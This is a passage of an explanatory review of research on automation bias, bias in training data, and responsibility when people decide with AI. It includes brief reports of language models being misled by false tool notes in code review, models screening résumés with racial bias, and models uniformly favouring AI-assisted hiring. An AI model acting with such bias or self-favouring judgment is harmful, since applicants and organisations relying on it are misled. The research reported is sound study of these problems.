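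Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate of automation bias in a pathology experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. An estimate counted as right if it and the true figure were on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the estimates made with the AI's help, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with the 6% to 11% that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported in a 2012 review of other medical fields.

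The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where this error could not occur because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. With 28 experts and 20 images, the total was 560 aided estimates, and 7% of that is about 39. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert had been right in 120 of the 560, the experts gave up a right answer in about a third of those cases.

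Some of the 39 reversals may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 27% for a borderline image might estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI. The experiment had no second unaided round, so it could not measure how often this happens. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

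Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of clinical studies in which wrong advice from software raised the risk of an incorrect judgment by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if doctors would misjudge 20 of 100 cases without advice, they would misjudge about 25 of them with wrong advice.

### Army cadets and the public

Military staff may have only seconds to decide whether to trust a system that identifies targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change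 their answer.

The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The table shows how often people changed their answers.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
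| Still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

These figures seem to be shares of all rounds with advice, because the AI and human figures for the public add up to 23%, the share of those rounds in which the public changed their answer. If so, the rate under each description would be about twice as high, but the comparisons between descriptions would still hold.

Calling the adviser an AI made no significant difference in either group. Cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the young public sample barely responded to the description of testing. The 702 came from a sample of 9,000 adults in an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In that full sample, people changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when it was still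 in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-tested AI to an analyst who is prone to human error, which resembles the machine heuristic.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of the analysed rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages also count rounds where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

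Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain some of it. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, little better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were far more familiar.

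### ChatGPT users and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Their experiments used puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

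The second figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone. They consulted it on only 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If access had no effect when they didn't consult it, wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did.

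People with ChatGPT still did better overall. If ChatGPT is right half the time, these figures imply an average score of about 51%, five points higher than for people working alone. At the same rates of use, it would improve accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time. But access to ChatGPT also made people too confident. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without access, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

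Participants' answers in Shaw and Nave's study do not show how carefully they scrutinized ChatGPT's advice, since a careful reader can also find a wrong explanation convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational, and participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to mislead them.

In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers ChatGPT gave them, compared with 20.0% for participants without feedback or payment, and were also slightly more likely to follow right answers. Because the experiment combined feedback with payment, it cannot show which of them helped.

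A cash bonus alone made no consistent difference in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some could earn 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter.

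Everyone had the original table on screen, but some errors were much harder to find than others. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when finding them required understanding the rules for which emissions to count.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This made them accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work made them less likely to reject any figure, which is harmful only when the figure is wrong.

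People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures, and Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. An early failure made participants more careful in the life-support experiment, but seeing three wrong figures at the start did not have that effect on Beck's participants, some of whom may not have noticed the errors.

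### When people reject right advice

The annotation experiment also included a case of under-reliance. The AI's figure for the mobile phone company BlackBerry was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. The same lack of knowledge can therefore lead people to reject right advice as well as accept wrong advice.

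Distrust of the machine is another cause. Beck and colleagues summarise research in which people grew more averse to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms performed better than people overall. A person who trusts a new system too much could therefore trust it too little after one obvious failure.

Radiologists seem to give less weight to an AI than to each other in routine screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, Lunit's software and two radiologists examined the mammograms of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital. According to DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by a radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

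This does not show how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The two groups of women also differed in the evidence against recalling them. When only the AI flagged a woman, two radiologists had found nothing suspicious on her mammogram. When only one radiologist flagged her, the other radiologist and the AI had found nothing. Clinicians who trust two colleagues over one machine may be reasonable to do so, but they will still miss cancers if the machine is better at finding them.

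Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice from an AI (under-reliance) in 44.4% of the rounds analysed and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. But these figures probably include many people whose first answer already matched the advice, because the analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% is 519). A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and left it unchanged would then count as having rejected good advice.

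Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments use different measures as well as different people and tasks.

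| Study | How often the advice was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 55–80% |
| Taib and colleagues | 14 of 40 cancers missed | Cancers overlooked when the AI missed them | 61% (29% without AI) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Varied with the AI's real errors | Right answers abandoned, as a share of all aided estimates | 7% |
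| Kahn and colleagues | About half of the rounds | Switches to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong | 8% of cadets' rounds, 18% of the public's |
| Shaw and Nave | About half of the puzzles | Wrong answers followed when people consulted the AI | 80% |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 figures | Wrong figures accepted | 18–69%, depending on the error |

The highest results include mistakes that people would have made anyway. In the mammography and puzzle experiments, people who reached the same wrong answer independently can't be distinguished from those who followed the AI. The lower results from pathology and aircraft identification count only people who changed their answer. Answering before seeing the advice may have made these people more committed to their answers, so those experiments could understate how often people follow advice they see at the start.

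Planting errors in an experiment can make people follow wrong advice less often or more often. Frequent errors should make people more careful, but researchers can also choose unusually tempting errors, as Shaw and Nave did. Either way, the results do not measure how many errors people would accept in practice, where the system may fail far less often.

How often people follow wrong advice also depends on how easily they can check it. Beck's participants could compare digits on a screen, the cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and Skitka's simulator had reliable gauges. A radiologist who disagrees with the advice has only the image and their own judgment to go on.

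Low stakes may explain some of the high rates. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. The four that found no automation bias all tested specialists on tasks that matched their work. But specialists in the mammography experiments were also doing familiar work, and the effects were still large, so expertise does not remove the problem. However, these specialists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

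Clinicians also accept software errors when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Although they could examine the patient, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

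### Language models that trust other tools

Organisations sometimes use a language model to check another program's output, and the model can also follow wrong advice. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a program that analyses code automatically. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These notes reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations.

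False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. Among the mammogram readers, too, false reassurance did more harm than false alarms. Reviewers have less reason to look after reassurance than after a warning, which points to something they can examine. Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably solve the problem.

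## How bias in training data passes unnoticed into decisions

Reviewers could catch most of the errors in the experiments so far, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false alarm, by checking one decision at a time. Bias against a group is harder to catch because each decision may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Even if no programmer is prejudiced, bias can enter a system through the records that developers use to train it.

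### Five steps from old records to a new decision

Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra nursing care to its sickest members and uses a model to choose them. The developers start with records of past care, which show what doctors treated and charged for. If a member couldn't take time off work to see a doctor, there is no bill, so the records omit both the illness and the reason it went untreated.

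Next, the developers need something for the model to predict. Illness has no single measure, but every member has a yearly cost, so they choose cost. Cost is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what its users care about. Using it hides the difference between a healthy member and a sick one with low costs.

The model then learns which features of the records are associated with high costs. If a healthy member and a sick but untreated one have similar records, they get similar forecasts. Leaving out race or income does not prevent this, because last year's bills already reflect who could get care.

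The software shows each forecast as a single score, without the unit or the reasons. A nurse who reads "risk: 96th percentile" may take it as a risk of serious illness, when it is a forecast of spending.

Finally, somebody acts on the score, which removes evidence that could have shown it was wrong. A member who doesn't get a nurse may keep getting little care and costing little, so next year's records seem to confirm the low score.

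### A perfect forecast that admits the wrong patients

Checking a model's accuracy can miss the problem. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and illness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. A member of group A costs one unit for each point of illness. Group B's members get less care, so they cost 70% as much at the same level of illness. The model predicts everyone's cost perfectly, and the insurer admits anyone whose predicted cost is above 63.

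| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Illness needed to cost more than 63 | Above 63 | Above 90 |
| Members admitted | 370 | 100 |
| Members admitted if the 470 sickest got the places | 235 | 235 |

Choosing by illness would give places to 135 more members of group B, with illness levels between 76.5 and 90. Those places instead go to 135 healthier members of group A, with levels between 63 and 76.5.

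An audit of the model's accuracy would find no errors in either group. An auditor might notice that the programme admits 37% of group A and 10% of group B, but the same gap would appear if group A really were sicker. Many people may well accept that explanation, as experiments by Bonezzi and Ostinelli suggest. To find the bias, the auditor has to compare how sick people in each group are at the same score. At any score, group B's members are 43% sicker (1 ÷ 0.7).

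### The algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who received further information and considered whether the patients would benefit.

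The researchers tested whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, whatever their race. If *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies:

*E*[*Y* | *R*, White] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, Black]

The result depends on which outcome is measured. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, reports that the software predicted costs accurately. But when the outcome was illness, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients at the same percentile.

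Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the bias, 46.5% of the patients selected automatically would have been Black, compared with the actual 17.7%. A simple count of those selected would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the software might have seemed to favour them, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients.

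The average Black patient also cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for the average White patient. Dividing by the number of chronic illnesses gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, a ratio of 71%. The comparison is crude because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others, but it suggests that the 70% in the invented example is realistic. Healthcare Dive reports that health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients, which must be a comparison of equally ill patients.

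Doctors' judgment seems to have done little to correct the bias. In the study's sample, 18.2% of patients in the programme were Black, almost the same share as among those selected automatically. Doctors could add patients with lower scores, but a doctor considering one patient at a time would have no reason to suspect that a whole group's scores were too low.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased* in Becker's Hospital Review. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that tools of this type assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

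### Recruiters with a biased adviser

Employers often rely on a person to catch a hiring system's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who chose applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore chose either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others.

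After a first round without help, participants saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. The table shows the estimated share of trials in which they chose more White candidates than others.

| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White, one other | 49% | 54% |
| White in about three quarters of cases | 75% | 70% |
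| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| White in about a quarter of cases | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the moderately biased recommendations so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted the most extreme recommendations only slightly.

The 90% figure is the share of trials with a White majority, so it does not directly show individual applicants' chances of an interview. For high-status jobs, it implies that when the AI recommended only White candidates, a White applicant had a 95% chance and an equally qualified non-White applicant had a 55% chance. Without the AI, both had about a 75% chance.

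Following the AI was not necessarily careless. The candidates were equally good, so nothing in their résumés contradicted the advice, and a participant who had to leave somebody out could reasonably use it to break the tie. A single list also gave little sign of bias. An unbiased system picking two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White ones a sixth of the time. Each participant saw only one list that completely favoured one group, but the employer, with access to every list, could have seen the pattern.

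Distrust did not fully protect participants either. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of choosing mostly White candidates for a high-status job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants' associations between race and status, measured with a word-sorting test, did not help predict their choices. Taking that test before choosing seemed to shift preferences by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

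### Testing language models for bias

The AI in this experiment was simulated, but Wilson and colleagues based its moderate bias on the rankings of three real language models. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models screening résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

A model could pass a test with questions about whether race should affect hiring and still rank people unfairly. The three models that Wilson and colleagues used for ranking converted each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, so they produced no opinions to test. An employer can find bias in such a system only by changing the names on résumés and comparing the rankings.

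Bias in a written summary is harder to test for, because a summary can be biased without any single word being wrong. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares summaries that models wrote for candidates whose names suggested different demographic groups. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, connected a candidate's experience with the "collaborative and innovative environment" of a senior scientific job. For a candidate from another group, it mentioned the job's "collaborative and communicative aspects". The first summary scored 0.97 on a scale of how much initiative the wording conveyed, and the second scored 0.06. A recruiter who read either summary would probably find nothing wrong with it.

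These are extreme examples, and the differences did not always favour the same group. With another model, Llama, one group scored much higher in one pair and much lower in another. A test that averages over many résumés could therefore show no bias even if some applicants get noticeably weaker summaries. Differences in both directions could also be random variation in the model's wording. To distinguish bias from random variation, a tester would have to generate several summaries for each name and check whether the gap between names is larger than the variation among summaries for the same name.

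*BiasLab* found that the language models it tested uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's view when deciding whether to use AI in hiring.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can also add bias by choosing which advice to follow. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no sign of automation bias when they compared predictions from an algorithm with those from a human expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

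Dutch police officers were similarly selective when researchers gave them advice from a mock crime-prediction system. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Intuition may help officers reject bad recommendations, but it may also lead them to reject good ones that contradict their prejudices.

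Selective review can lead to biased decisions even when the system itself is unbiased. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful mistakes about each of two groups. A reviewer corrects 50 of the mistakes about the first group but only 20 of those about the second, because the rest seem plausible to the reviewer. The final decisions then contain 50 harmful mistakes about the first group and 80 about the second. An audit of the system alone would miss this difference, so an organisation also has to audit the decisions that people make with the system.

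### People who learn a machine's mistakes

Replacing a biased system may not immediately remove its influence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in images of cells. Participants practised until they could do this. Some then classified 60 images with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right about 50 of them. It was wrong about all ten images in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60% to 40%.

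In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers removed the AI, participants who had used it still misclassified 18% of such images, compared with 5% for the others. When shown five new images with equal numbers of each colour, those who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

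In a third experiment, the error rate barely fell after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing errors was not enough to stop people from copying them. Practising without the AI first did not help much either. People who did so misclassified 7% of the critical images on their own, then 37% once they had its advice.

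Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying full attention again after relying on a machine, or that they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The results for the evenly split images favour the second explanation, since someone who was merely inattentive would have no reason to lean in the AI's direction. Learning from a system that is usually right is also sensible when nobody tells you which answers are correct.

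The experiments tested people immediately after they had used the AI, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. Participants were students and online volunteers with no experience of the task, and a doctor with years of practice may be less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But the effect extends beyond cell images. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI became more biased themselves in several kinds of task, including one with a widely used image generator. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that a warning about possible errors reduced the effect in a later experiment.

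If people's biased decisions later become training data, the bias can carry over into the next model. An auditor who then compares that model's decisions with those of human experts may find that they agree, and take this as evidence that both are right.

### A test of fairness explanations

One possible remedy is to show reviewers, while they are deciding, how biased the system is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no professional experience of parole decisions. Participants granted or denied parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. They worked under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

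Agreement with the AI was 58.9% without the charts and 56.6% with them, so the charts did not significantly reduce automation bias. Participants also rated the version with charts as harder to use. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that decisions became fairer. For each participant, they calculated the difference between accuracy on Black and White candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average difference fell from 26.6 points without AI to 11.1 with the charts. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and this kind of gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased.

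With eight decisions, a participant judges four candidates of each race, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that race by 25 percentage points. An unbiased participant will often make one more mistake about one race than the other, and because the measure ignores which race had the higher accuracy, these chance gaps do not cancel out when averaged. The last column shows the average gap expected from unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time.

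| Condition | Decisions | Reported racial gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| Recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so the study provides no good evidence that participants were racially biased at the start or that the charts made them fairer. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly, but the gaps expected by chance suggest that they did. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would solve the problem.

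### Is a model's bias easier to correct than a person's?

Defenders of algorithms argue that a model's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. A tester can give a model the same résumé under a thousand names, but a manager would soon notice. In a 2004 experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This was strong evidence of discrimination, but it offered no simple way to change the behavior of the many people responsible.

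The health-care software was much easier to change. When the model also predicted how many chronic illnesses a patient would have in the next year, the racial bias fell by 84%, according to NIHCM, a US health policy foundation. A developer can make that change once and apply it everywhere the software is used. But until somebody finds the bias, it spreads just as widely, and there may be less pressure to look for it because people feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

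To detect such a bias, an auditor needs each person's score and group membership, and a measure of what the score is supposed to represent, such as illness rather than cost. To explain it, the auditor also needs to know what the developers trained the model to predict, on which data and by what method. Obermeyer and colleagues had this information, and write that without it researchers "can only guess" at the cause. Correcting the model requires someone with the power to retrain or replace it, usually the vendor.

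Outsiders often have much less information about a model. Daish and colleagues took their parole cases from data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the model, so they had to fill their bias charts with random numbers. An employer who buys a screening service may have every applicant's score and still not know what the vendor trained the model to predict.

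A better label can still be incomplete. Counting chronic illnesses measures need better than counting dollars does, but an illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients have less access to doctors, they may have more undiagnosed illness, which would make the true gap larger than 26%. The 84% improvement would not account for the missing diagnoses, and neither the corrected model nor a doctor reading the same records could detect them.

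## How responsibility shifts between people and machines

When a decision made with a machine harms someone, "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who has to explain it, and who has to pay for it. The answers can differ. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death but does not deserve blame. Most people would still expect him to tell the parents what happened, and an insurer might pay compensation.

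*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds a forward-looking sense of responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It also distinguishes the explanations that individuals owe each other from those that public agencies owe citizens. An agency that relies on software gives some of its discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise.

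A clerk who tells a customer that "the system decided to refuse your claim" blurs these meanings. The statement is roughly true about the cause, because a score from the software led to the refusal. But it also suggests that the software is to blame and that the clerk has nothing to explain, and neither follows. Inie and colleagues point out that the word "deciding" presents a computer both as acting independently and as thinking. The clerk could have said, "We refuse claims that score above 80, and nobody looked at yours," which makes clear that people chose the threshold and skipped the review.

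Companies may benefit when people blame a machine. In the hiring experiments by Bigman and colleagues, participants held a company less liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human specialist. But these experiments compared a machine with a person, so they do not show that calling the same machine a decision-maker instead of an aid would shift blame.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

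Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. On this view, people deserve blame only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

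This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while in use, because no manual can specify what it will do. Matthias's example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. The operator gave no bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular error. Matthias expected society to keep using such machines and so face more and more such cases. Almost two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss".

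How convincing this argument is depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. But people blame a drunk driver who could not have known which pedestrian he would hit, because he knowingly took the risk. A company that releases a system with a known error rate has also made a choice that others can judge. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. The responsibility gap is then smaller, covering only harm from risks that the company disclosed and that were reasonable to take.

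Societies already handle some harm of this kind. Matthias writes that if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and everybody shares the cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each outcome. They still think the gaps matter, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims may go without compensation.

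Other philosophers reject the problem or welcome it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates such a gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are an advantage of autonomous machines. For instance, when two patients need a hospital's last bed, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor a terrible burden. But the patient who lost the bed would still be owed an explanation, so such decisions should be explained even when it is better that no one is blamed for them.

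### Elish's moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that there would be nobody to blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that people would blame whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks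 after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it "Primarily on Human Error".

Formal rules, like headlines, can shift responsibility from machines to people. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to Elish, certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Because this autopilot had met that standard, only the crew could be said to have failed. Yet the handover is a known weakness, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983, and two of the three pilots had flown mostly highly automated aircraft.

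People sometimes blame the machine rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator could have intervened. This is plausible but rests on a few cases that Elish selected. A stronger test would compare early news coverage with the final investigations across a large set of accidents.

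The two accounts are compatible, because Matthias asks whom people can fairly blame, while Elish asks whom they actually blame. The situation Matthias describes may even lead to the one Elish describes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that people who find no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

### Are designers and deployers always answerable?

*AI and Responsibility* argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, meets both conditions. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time, so he owes them at least an account of what he did.

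The same reasoning applies to the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contribute to an accident with a self-driving car. Adding more people does not reduce what each one owes, because responsibility is not a fixed amount shared among them. A small contribution may weaken the duty to explain, but does not remove it.

Kiener deliberately defines responsibility as having to answer, not as deserving blame, so this is only a partial reply to Matthias. Every engineer could truthfully answer that they took every reasonable precaution, and nobody would be to blame. Kiener also accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice. A victim's family could receive fifty partial explanations and never learn why the accident happened, unless one organisation has the duty to combine them.

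### The three accounts and one crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a video on a mobile device, Fortune (2019) reported. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Elish reports would probably have stopped the car in time.

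Matthias's account fits at most one part of this accident, since perhaps nobody at Uber could have predicted how the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle. Uber later said its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but being able to fix a failure afterwards does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. Managers did not need to foresee that particular failure, however. They knew the software was experimental, so they could expect it to fail sometimes, and they chose how much protection to provide when it did.

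Elish's account fits the first reactions well. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. But the driver was partly to blame, because she chose to watch a video. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report. Bainbridge thought motivated people could keep watching an uneventful display for longer than that, up to half an hour.

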